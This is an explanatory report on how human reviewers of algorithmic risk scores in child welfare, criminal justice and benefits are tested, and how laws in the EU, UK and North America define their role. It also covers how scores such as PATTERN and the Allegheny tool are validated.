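# Human review of algorithmic risk scores: how reviewers and scores are tested

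## What does it mean for a person to review a risk score?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates the likelihood of a stated outcome for a person or case, such as rearrest, fraud, or the removal of a child from home. Courts, probation services, child-protection agencies, benefit offices, employers and insurers use such scores. Because the scores are sometimes wrong and the decisions are serious, many laws and agency policies require a person, called the reviewer, to look at the score before anyone acts on it. This requirement is based on the assumption, which researchers can test, that the reviewer will notice when the score is wrong and make a better decision.

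More agencies are about to depend on human review of risk scores. In 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, a US federal agency that funds child-welfare services, awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive tools, including some for sorting hotline calls. Alex Adams, who heads the agency, told StateScoop that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making" (*ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*).

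### From a phone call to an investigation

Suppose a teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calls the child-abuse hotline about two siblings who come to school hungry. State law lets the county either investigate or dismiss such reports. Since 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has provided a risk score to help the county's call screeners decide.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the steps. The screener records the allegation, checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds any other relevant household members. The county matches the names to records in its data warehouse, which cover earlier referrals, public benefits, jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health. The screener then runs the model, which uses those records to estimate the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two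 years.

The screen shows a score from 1 to 20. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, made the original scale by sorting estimated probabilities into twenty bands with 5 percent of cases in each, so the score is a rank. Two referrals that both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than two that score 6 and 10. A score of 20 also doesn't mean that removal is likely. On a similar 20-point tool in Douglas County, Colorado, a child with the top score had a 35 percent chance of placement outside the home within two years, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*. The software showed caseworkers that percentage next to the score, but they discussed only the score.

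Someone also has to decide whose risk the score describes when a call concerns several children. The first version of the Allegheny tool showed the screener only the highest estimate. In an example from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), two siblings had four estimates (12, 15, 7 and 11), and the screener saw only the 15. It came from a second model, which predicted whether anyone would report the child again. The county later dropped that model because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

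Cut-offs then turn some scores into recommendations. If the teacher's call scores 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss. In all other cases the screener sees the number and no default. The cut-off of 18 is a policy choice. During a redesign that began in 2017, the developers planned to lower it to 16, which would have flagged a quarter of calls instead of 15 percent, but by 2024 the county was again describing a cut-off of 18.

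At the review stage, an intake supervisor can override either default. If the decision is to investigate, a different worker visits the family. Neither that investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so the screener and the supervisor are its only reviewers. If they wrongly let a flag stand, the investigator will at least form a fresh view of the family, but nobody will reconsider a call they wrongly dismiss unless someone calls again.

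The same chain exists in other settings, with different reviewers. A judge reads a score before setting bail, and a probation officer uses one to choose a level of supervision. In a benefit office, a fraud investigator may receive claims that have high scores. Recruiters see scores for job applicants, and insurance staff see them for claims. Reviewers differ in how much they can learn firsthand. A bail judge may have the defendant in the room, while a hotline screener often decides without anyone having met the family.

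### Raters and reviewers

A rater supplies or codes the answers that an instrument uses to compute a risk score, while a reviewer sees the score and decides whether to follow it. Public discussion of "the human in the loop" tends to treat these two jobs as one.

Most bail and parole tools combine court records with a questionnaire that an official administers, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer on criminal-justice tools. The pretrial services officer who fills in the form is the rater, and the judge who reads the score is the reviewer. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that Kentucky and New Jersey adopted, uses records alone. In child welfare, many agencies still have employees work through a standard set of weighted questions, a process that Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes as prone to error and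 bias. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services likewise objects that the forms have to be short, some items call for subjective answers, and workers make mistakes in completing them. The county has a reason to criticize questionnaires because it uses a competing kind of tool, but these are ordinary weaknesses of questionnaires.

Rating a case and reviewing a score call for different skills, and a probation officer can code questionnaires accurately for years without learning when to disbelieve a high score. A good rater asks each question as the manual intends, knows what counts as a prior incident, and gives the answer a trained colleague would give. An agency can check this by giving two raters the same file and comparing their answers. A good reviewer has to know which records went into the score, what outcome it predicts, and how often scores at that level are wrong, and has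 to recognize when a case differs from the others in a way that matters.

People confuse the two jobs partly because one person may do both. The Allegheny screener acts partly as a rater, because the model draws on the records of everyone the screener attaches to the call, and leaving out a stepfather can change the score. In the process that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, the screener also rated the child's risk and safety, each from 1 to 3, before seeing the score. Those ratings were part of the reviewer's job and did not enter the model. They recorded the screener's judgment before the score could influence it.

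### What reviewers are asked to do

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that the policies rely on people to correct mistaken or biased predictions and to respond to individual circumstances. These are different tasks, and a reviewer may be able to do some of them well but not others.

Catching data errors is the most mechanical of these tasks. The software may have linked a stranger's record to the mother, or missed that a case closed years ago. To check, the reviewer needs the underlying records and time to read them. Chouldechova and colleagues estimate that reading the history of everyone named on a call could take hours, and the county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

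Reviewers can do more by adding facts that the score lacks, and this is the best argument for having a reviewer at all. The Allegheny model uses nothing from the allegation itself, so it can miss an acute incident that the caller has just described. The Douglas County tool has the same gap. Eiermann and colleagues recorded a caseworker there who wanted to investigate an injury to a child regardless of the score, and who guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's history. Caseworkers also trusted reports from a doctor or police officer more than those from an adult in the middle of a divorce.

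Policies also give reviewers the job of noticing bias, which is much harder because a screener sees one call at a time. Detecting that a score runs too high for one group takes hundreds of cases.

Reviewers also consider aims other than risk. A judge has to weigh a defendant's liberty. A caseworker may dismiss a call because the family already has a social worker, and four of the Douglas County dismissals were made for this reason despite the score. Departing from a score for such reasons does not imply that the score was wrong. Finally, review makes a named official responsible for the decision. Allegheny County has responded to concerns about its tool by stressing that supervisors have full discretion. Green objects that such arrangements let agencies and vendors shift blame onto front-line staff.

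An observer can't easily tell whether a reviewer is doing these things or only appears to be. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of meetings that covered 207 referrals, and caseworkers saw a score for some of them. Caseworkers who disagreed with a score said that it relied too heavily on the past or missed the context. They accepted scores that matched the team's own view, and the researchers found no instance of anyone criticizing one. The complaints were often accurate, since the tool did leave out the current report, but a reviewer who raises them only against unwelcome scores may be using them to justify a decision already made. The evidence comes from one county soon after it began using the tool, and the transcripts cannot show which of the disputed decisions were right.

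### The terms used in testing

*Reliability* means that the same case gets the same score no matter who scores it. When people fill in the answers, *inter-rater reliability* measures how much different raters agree.

*Validity* is whether the score measures what its users take it to measure, and *predictive validity* is how well scores match the outcomes that later occur. A score can be reliable without being valid. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the current web page of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 paper gives the outcome as removal by a judge. A model could predict removals well and still miss harm that never reaches a court.

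The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the outcome. Before the county began using the tool, 13 percent of the children whose referrals it investigated were placed outside the home within two years.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In tests on past referrals, Chouldechova and colleagues report an AUC of 0.74 for a copy of the original Allegheny model and 0.80 for the best replacement they tried.

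A risk score is *calibrated* when predicted rates match observed rates, so that 20 percent of the cases scored at 20 percent turn out to have the outcome. It is calibrated across groups when the same score corresponds to the same observed rate in each group. The copied Allegheny model was not calibrated across groups at the top of its scale. A score of 20, the highest possible, led to placement in 50 percent of cases involving Black children and 30 percent of those involving White children.

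An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers do not follow.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss problems it fails to flag. A screener makes an error of commission by sending an investigator because the score is high, even though clear facts in the call point against it. If the screener takes no action on a dangerous call because no alert appeared, that is an error of omission.

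### Same override rate, different reviewers

In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 cases, of which 500 are truly harmful, a base rate of 5 percent. Its score flags 1,000 cases for investigation, and 250 of those are harmful. The *precision* of the flags, meaning the share that are correct, is only 25 percent, even though a flagged case is five times as likely to be harmful as a case drawn at random. Most scores produce a large share of false flags when the base rate is low.

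If a reviewer then upholds 80 percent of the true flags and 40 percent of the false ones, 500 flags remain, 200 of them true, and precision rises to 40 percent. False flags fall from 750 to 300, but the reviewer also dismisses 50 harmful cases that the score had flagged. Whether sparing 450 families an investigation is worth missing 50 harmful cases is a question of values.

A second reviewer decides by tossing a coin and upholds half of the flags. A third has some skill but often judges wrongly, and upholds 100 of the true flags and 400 of the false ones.

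| | Flags upheld | Harmful | Not harmful | Precision | Harmful cases dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 25% | 0 |
| Discerning reviewer | 500 | 200 | 300 | 40% | 50 |
| Coin-tosser | 500 | 125 | 375 | 25% | 125 |
| Wrong instincts | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 150 |

All three reviewers override 50 percent of the flags and reduce the number of false ones, so an agency that published only the reduction in false flags would make tossing a coin look useful. The reviewers differ in which flags they reject. The discerning reviewer rejects 60 percent of the false flags and 20 percent of the true ones, while the coin-tosser rejects half of each. Psychologists summarize the gap between two such rates as a single number, d-prime. None of the three can catch the 250 harmful cases that the score missed unless someone also reads the 9,000 unflagged files, where about one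 case in 36 is harmful.

The table is easy to fill in because the example includes the right answers. A real agency has only a log of recommendations and decisions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that from December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed the recommendation in 61 percent of referrals marked for automatic investigation. The other 39 percent could have come from any of these reviewers, or a mixture of them, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that override rates varied between supervisors. The county also can't learn later who was right in every case, because when a supervisor dismisses a call, no investigator checks what was happening in the home. An agency therefore needs some other way to find out which reviewer it has.

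## What do laws and official rules require of human reviewers?

Most rules on human review set out the authority and knowledge a reviewer should have, but don't require an agency to find out whether its reviewers catch errors. The drafters assume that a person with that authority and knowledge will catch them.

Green's survey covers 41 documents, of which 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern US risk scores in criminal justice or child welfare. Green sorted them into three groups by how much they demand of the reviewer.

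Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, which they usually call "solely automated". Some ban these decisions by default, while others allow them if the person affected gets certain protections, most often the right to have a human look at the decision afterward. An agency can easily satisfy such a rule on paper, because any human participation may take a decision outside the rule's scope.

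Another fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, a score for the risk of rearrest, advised agencies to encourage staff to override it where appropriate. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court likewise let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion about each defendant. The court also required written warnings on reports containing the score. One warning was that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, so judges had to allow for a weakness without knowing its size.

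The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful", because a person can have full authority and still approve whatever the algorithm produces. Green found that, under these documents, a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should weigh all the relevant information without depending on the score. None of them gave a standard for judging whether a particular reviewer does this. Regulators have since written more detailed definitions, and the newest rules in Europe and North America differ mainly in the standards they set.

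### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

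An organization can therefore avoid falling under Article 22 by having a person make the decision. European data-protection authorities advised in 2018 that this person's oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this route. The case concerned SCHUFA, a credit bureau that sells German lenders scores for how likely a borrower is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data and reasoning behind her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low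 scores. The Court reasoned that, on SCHUFA's view, applicants could not get an explanation from either company, because the bureau would not owe them one if it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not computed.

Under the ruling, the legal test depends partly on what reviewers actually do. If loan officers have full power to ignore the score but almost never use it, the bureau is still making automated decisions. But this is an incomplete test of review, because officers who decided by coin toss would weaken the link between score and refusal as much as officers who judged carefully.

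It is less clear how Article 22 applies when a score only selects cases for a closer look. In April 2024, the Dutch government asked the country's data-protection authority how the article applies to software that selects tax returns and benefit claims. The authority replied that October in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A member of parliament then asked whether the SCHUFA ruling was stricter than the authority's reading, which led to another government letter, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). Child-abuse hotline scores raise the same difficulty, since a high score leads to a visit and not directly to a child's removal.

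Companies can face large fines for having no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch authority, working with its French counterpart, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The case covered events from 2018 to 2022. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, the company suspended some drivers when its systems flagged them for taking detours to inflate fares, and the authority found that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It has appealed (law firm Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). The dispute is over whether a person took part at all, so it gives other companies little guidance on how good a reviewer has to be.

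The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the reviewer's job in more detail. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and life and health insurance. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The developer only has to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and might argue that a notice on the screen or a page in the manual is enough.

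Article 26 covers the organization that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines deployers to include any public authority "using an AI system under its authority", so a benefit office that uses such a system is a deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The Act doesn't say how deployers should check that someone is competent.

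It sets stricter requirements for the system itself. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and state their accuracy in the instructions for use. A deployer could therefore know the error rate of its score without having one for the staff who check it.

These duties may not apply to some risk scores. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A statistical model trained on past cases fits the definition, but a questionnaire whose weights were chosen by a committee may not, even if officials rely on it just as heavily.

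Article 4, which covered staff more generally, originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". This duty applied from February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on EU and national authorities to encourage literacy, while keeping the training requirement in Article 26 unchanged. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 2026, then amended Article 4. Neither the original wording nor the Commission's proposal required a test of what staff had learned.

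The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, most of which were due to start in August 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on human review of scores.

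The Dutch authority has tried to explain what Article 22 demands in practice. Its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on European guidelines, research, court decisions and its own staff's experience, and used Article 14 of the AI Act to help interpret Article 22. The final version appeared on July 23, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects the reviewer to consider all relevant factors, including ones that the algorithm never received. A reviewer who only checks that the software had the right income and address would not meet this expectation.

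### The United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Most of the Act's data-protection changes took effect on February 5, 2026.

The new law is more permissive than the EU's. A UK organization may let a machine make most significant decisions, with tighter limits where the data are sensitive, such as health records. It must provide the safeguards in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act. People must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it, and obtain human intervention. For many scores, an organization can therefore choose whether to have a reviewer before the decision or offer one afterward. In its guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO, the UK's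 data-protection regulator, calls the first "human involvement" and the second "human intervention". A reviewer who intervenes afterward sees only the cases that people bring, and so is unlikely to see mistakes that favor the person or that the person never notices.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on March 31, 2026. One part of it, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what meaningful involvement requires. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the result, and should have the ability, discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the decision and have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

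These criteria apply to every decision about a person. The ICO says "ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient", because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. If an employer rejects 1,000 applicants by score and a manager reads 50 of the files, the other 950 rejections are automated decisions. The ICO objects to spot checks as a substitute for review. An organization can still sample its reviewers' decisions to see how well the reviewers work, but the draft doesn't require this.

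Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. If nobody reviews the result, the decision remains automated, however accurate a rater is. The organization should also keep a record of how a person took part.

The ICO's examples suggest the standard isn't especially demanding. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human-resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, but doesn't mention whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation or checked that the clock was working. In another example, from *What is ADM?* (2026), an insurer scores drivers by analyzing their social media posts and sets the premium from that score with no meaningful human involvement, which makes it an automated decision. If an underwriter read the file before setting the premium, and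 the other criteria were met, the decision could stop counting as automated even if no one had shown that underwriters can tell a wrong score from a right one.

The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The consultation closed on May 29, 2026, and the ICO indicated that the final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In mid-November, an ICO report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the final version seems not to have appeared by then. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

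The 2025 Act lets ministers settle some of these questions first, by making regulations on whether a particular type of case has meaningful human involvement. They could rule that a review does not count if the reviewer has no time to read the file, but they could also declare a common form of review meaningful without evidence that it catches mistakes.

### North America

Canada requires more human review when the stakes are higher. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an assessment that assigns each system one of four impact levels. Decisions may be fully automated at the lower two levels, but at the upper two, people must intervene at specific points and make the final decision. Training requirements also rise with the impact level. In the directive's original table, level I required no training, and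 level II required only documentation of the system's design and functions. Level III added training courses, and level IV made them recurring. Level IV also required a way to verify that employees had completed the courses, but not a test of what they had learned.

The United States has no general federal law on human review of algorithmic risk scores, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for the government's own systems. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, monitor them afterward, provide suitable human oversight, and arrange training and assessment for the people who operate them. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

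Of the binding rules discussed here, M-25-21 comes closest to a competence test for reviewers because it mentions assessment. Each agency decides what the assessment contains, so one might give staff files with known errors, while another might use a short quiz after an online course. The memorandum governs federal agencies' own use of AI, so by its terms it does not apply to a county that buys a child-welfare score with a federal grant.

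The First Step Act of 2018, an older statute, is more specific, though mostly about raters. It required the Justice Department to develop a system for scoring federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. The scores affect whether prisoners can use earned credits to leave prison early. The law requires initial training, continuing education and periodic updates for the prison employees who administer the system. Every year, the department must audit the system's use and review and validate the system itself. The stated aim of the training and audits is "appropriate and consistent" use. An audit of how consistently raters use the system would not show whether an official who sees the finished score can tell when it is wrong about a prisoner.

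California's privacy agency has written one of the clearest definitions of a human reviewer. Its rules cover businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the technology, and the business doesn't have to offer the notices and opt-outs they would otherwise require. Businesses already using covered technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

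A regulator could check whether reviewers interpret scores correctly. A recruiter who mistakes an applicant's rank for a probability of success doesn't know how to use the output. But even a recruiter who reads every score correctly may be unable to pick out the applicants the scores underrate.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that would let people appeal an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, have a human review it. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, after failing to agree on changes to its substance. Revisions were still under discussion when they set that date, so the 2024 text may not reflect a Colorado employer's present duties.

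The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, offers the most direct wording on competence in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Item MAP 3.4 calls on organizations to define, assess and document their processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency". Proficiency is more relevant than training because it concerns what people can do after the course. NIST lets each organization choose the measure and pass mark.

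### Qualified people and measured performance

The table compares what an organization would have to show about its reviewers and its score under each of the main rules. Colorado's rule is absent because its text was still open to revision.

| Rule | Who must review | Training | Must anyone test the reviewer's competence? | Must anyone validate the score? | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Someone with authority and competence to change the result, if the decision is to count as human | Not specified | No | Not specifically | May 2018 |
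| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns to oversight | "Necessary" training | No | Yes, against metrics set in advance | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft guidance | Someone with discretion and authority, in every case that is to count as human | Enough to understand logic, limits and risks | No | Not under this article | February 2026; guidance still in draft |
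| Canada's directive | A human makes the final decision at the top two impact levels | Courses at the top two levels | No; at the top level, departments verify completion | Departments test data for bias and monitor outcomes | April 2020 |
| OMB M-25-21 | Suitable human oversight of high-impact uses | Yes | Agencies must provide assessment; no method or pass mark | Yes, testing before deployment | April 2026 |
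| First Step Act | No separate reviewer; prison employees administer the system | Initial, continuing and periodic | Annual audits of use, not individual tests | Yes, every year | December 2018 |
| California's privacy rules | Someone who can interpret the output and change the decision, if it is to count as human | Not specified | No | Not as a general duty | January 2027 |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | The organization defines this | The organization defines this | Yes, it should assess proficiency | Yes, it should show validity and reliability | January 2023 |

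Most of these rules, including the AI Act, the UK criteria and California's definition, define a qualified reviewer by attributes that an organization can document from job descriptions, training records and software permissions. These records are useful because a reviewer who lacks authority or has never seen the manual is unlikely to correct many errors. But the unskilled reviewer in the earlier example, who rejected mostly correct flags, could have complete records too.

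Of the rules in the table, only M-25-21 and the NIST framework call for some assessment of the people who use the system, and neither sets a minimum level of performance. None requires an organization to measure what share of wrong scores its reviewers catch or how often they reject correct ones.

Lawmakers can reasonably leave the pass mark out of a statute, because the harm from each kind of error and the information available differ between, for example, a bail judge and an insurance clerk. Green accepts that a general standard can be appropriate when its application depends on context. But each agency should still choose a pass mark for its own reviewers. A law could require each organization to measure how well its reviewers detect errors and publish the result, without setting a minimum, much as the First Step Act requires yearly validation of the score.

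In the *Human review* page of its audit toolkit, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organizations to give reviewers adequate training and a manageable caseload, and to log overrides with the reasons for them. Among the "options to consider", it suggests "mystery shopping exercises", in which the organization supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. An organization that did this regularly could count how many of the planted errors its reviewers found.

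## How is a risk score tested for reliability and validity before it is used?

Rules that require an agency to validate a risk score rarely specify which tests to run, though a score can do well on some tests and badly on others. The results also show reviewers how many errors to expect in the scores and whether they could find those errors by reading the file carefully.

Two American federal tools are good examples because the government has published detailed results for both. Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) for people under supervision after a conviction. The Bureau of Prisons uses the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), the scoring system that Congress ordered in the First Step Act.

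### Agreement between raters

If people supply the answers, testers usually start by giving two raters the same files. The simplest result to report is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this overstates how reliable the raters are because they would agree on many cases by chance.

Suppose two raters sort the same 100 cases and each calls 20 of them high risk. They agree on 86 cases, 13 that both call high and 73 that both call low. If each had picked 20 cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because both would choose "high" 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "low" 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually filled:

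kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here, the kappa of 0.56 is a better guide to how the ratings affect people than the 86 percent agreement, because when one rater calls 20 people high risk, the other agrees on only 13 of them.

Percent agreement is most misleading when a category is rare. If two raters each call five of 100 cases high risk but pick none of the same people, they still agree on 90 cases, while kappa is slightly below zero. Kappa, however, depends on how common the categories are. Agreement of 86 percent gives a kappa of 0.72 if each rater calls half the cases high risk, and a lower kappa if each calls far fewer high risk. An agency should therefore publish the full cross-tabulation of the ratings along with kappa.

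Basic kappa suits categories. For a score in points, testers more often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases:

intraclass correlation = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance among raters of the same case)

If the variance between cases is 9 and the variance among raters of the same case is 3, the intraclass correlation is 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75. Some versions of this statistic ignore a constant gap between raters. If one officer always scores two points higher than a colleague, these versions can still equal 1, even though the two points will push some people over a cut-off. When a decision depends on a cut-off, the version that measures absolute agreement is the right one to use.

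A high value on either statistic shows only that raters are consistent. They may all have learned the same wrong reading of the manual.

### Ranking, rates and errors at the cut-off

Testing predictive validity requires at least three separate checks. The AUC measures only how well the score ranks people, so halving every estimated probability would make every estimate wrong without changing the AUC.

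A calibration check detects that mistake, but it needs many cases. If 20 of 100 people with the same predicted risk are arrested again, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 13 to 29 percent.

The remaining check is for errors at the cut-off where the agency will act. The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, reports these errors for PATTERN. The tool adds up points for items such as age, criminal history and misconduct in prison, with separate versions for men and women. For each sex, one version predicts "general" recidivism (any new arrest apart from minor traffic offenses, or a return to federal custody) and another predicts an arrest for violence. Prisoners who score medium or high on either can't earn five extra days of credit for every 30 days of programs,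 so a medium or high score serves as a flag. The review followed 40,293 people for three years after their release in fiscal year 2019.

| PATTERN version | AUC | Base rate | Flagged people who had the outcome | People without the outcome who were flagged | People with the outcome who were missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.775 | 46.8% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Men, violent | 0.770 | 18.9% | 32% | 38% | 22% |
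| Women, general | 0.776 | 31.4% | 61% | 11% | 64% |
| Women, violent | 0.745 | 5.5% | 18% | 7% | 76% |

The general and violence versions for men rank about equally well, but two-thirds of the general version's flags were correct, compared with about a third of the violence version's. The violence version flagged 16,018 men, of whom 5,169 had a new arrest for violence.

The base rate explains most of this, because the AUC takes no account of how common the outcome is. In the prison data, more than four men had no violent arrest for every man who had one, so 38 percent of the larger group comes to many more people than 78 percent of the smaller one. The share of correct flags follows from three numbers:

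correct flags = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If a score has a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.38, and 18.9 percent of men have a violent arrest, then 32 percent of the men it flags will have one. With the same error rates, the share of correct flags would rise to 67 percent if half of all men had a violent arrest, and fall to 11 percent at the women's base rate of 5.5 percent.

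The women's version of the violence score has nearly the same AUC as the men's, but it misses 76 percent of those who go on to have a violent arrest, compared with 22 percent for the men's version. This is mainly because only about one woman in 13 scores above its cut-off. The agency has to decide whether it is worse to miss people who go on to have a violent arrest or to flag people who don't, and the AUC does not reflect that decision.

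These figures also limit what anyone can expect of human review. The flag is wrong for 68 percent of the men who receive it, and their files may contain no errors. A reviewer can find a conviction that belongs to someone else, but identifying the 10,849 men who would stay out of trouble is much harder because it requires predicting better than the score does.

### Later years, other places and particular groups

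Developers often build a score on a random half of their data and test it on the other half. This helps them catch a formula that fits only the cases it was built on. But both halves come from the same years and offices, under the same policies, so the test can't show how well the score would work if any of these changed.

A test on later cases is harder to pass than one on cases from the same period, and it is closer to real use. A developer might build a score on people released in 2015 and test it on those released in 2018. Arrest practices, drug markets and the mix of cases will have changed by then, as they will again once the score is in use.

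A score can also fail when it is used in a new place. The outcome may be rarer there, the police may make arrests for different things, or a local database may record "prior incident" differently. An agency can check by scoring its own closed cases and comparing the results with known outcomes. If the score still ranks people by risk well but its predicted rates are wrong, the agency can keep it and re-estimate the probabilities. If the ranking is poor, the agency needs a different score. The federal courts worried about this when they replaced an older index. Johnson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *The Construction and Validation of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA)*, describe how five probation districts tried a commercial tool and officials met the developers of three well-known ones. The officials decided to build their own tool, partly because people convicted in federal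 courts are a distinctive population.

Testers repeat the checks by group because an average can hide poor performance for some groups. The AUC alone isn't enough here either, as research on the PCRA shows. The *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2018) summarizes work by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp on 14,310 people. The score strongly predicted arrest for both sexes, but women were less likely to be arrested than men with the same score. Similar work on age found that scores overestimated arrests among people over 40 and underestimated them among those 25 and younger, even though age is one of the items. A study of 34,794 Black and white people found that a given score meant essentially the same chance of arrest in both groups. Black people had higher scores on average, and criminal history accounted for about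 69 percent of the gap.

A new arrest policy, a change in who enters the system or a new way of filling in a field can make these results out of date. Any of these changes should prompt a new test before the next scheduled one.

### Whether the recorded outcome is the right one

All of the checks so far take the recorded outcome as the truth. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) uses ideas from the social sciences about what makes a measurement valid to form questions for an agency to answer before it builds anything, such as whether the task is a legitimate one to predict and whether the data suit it. A score that ranks and calibrates well can still fail on these questions.

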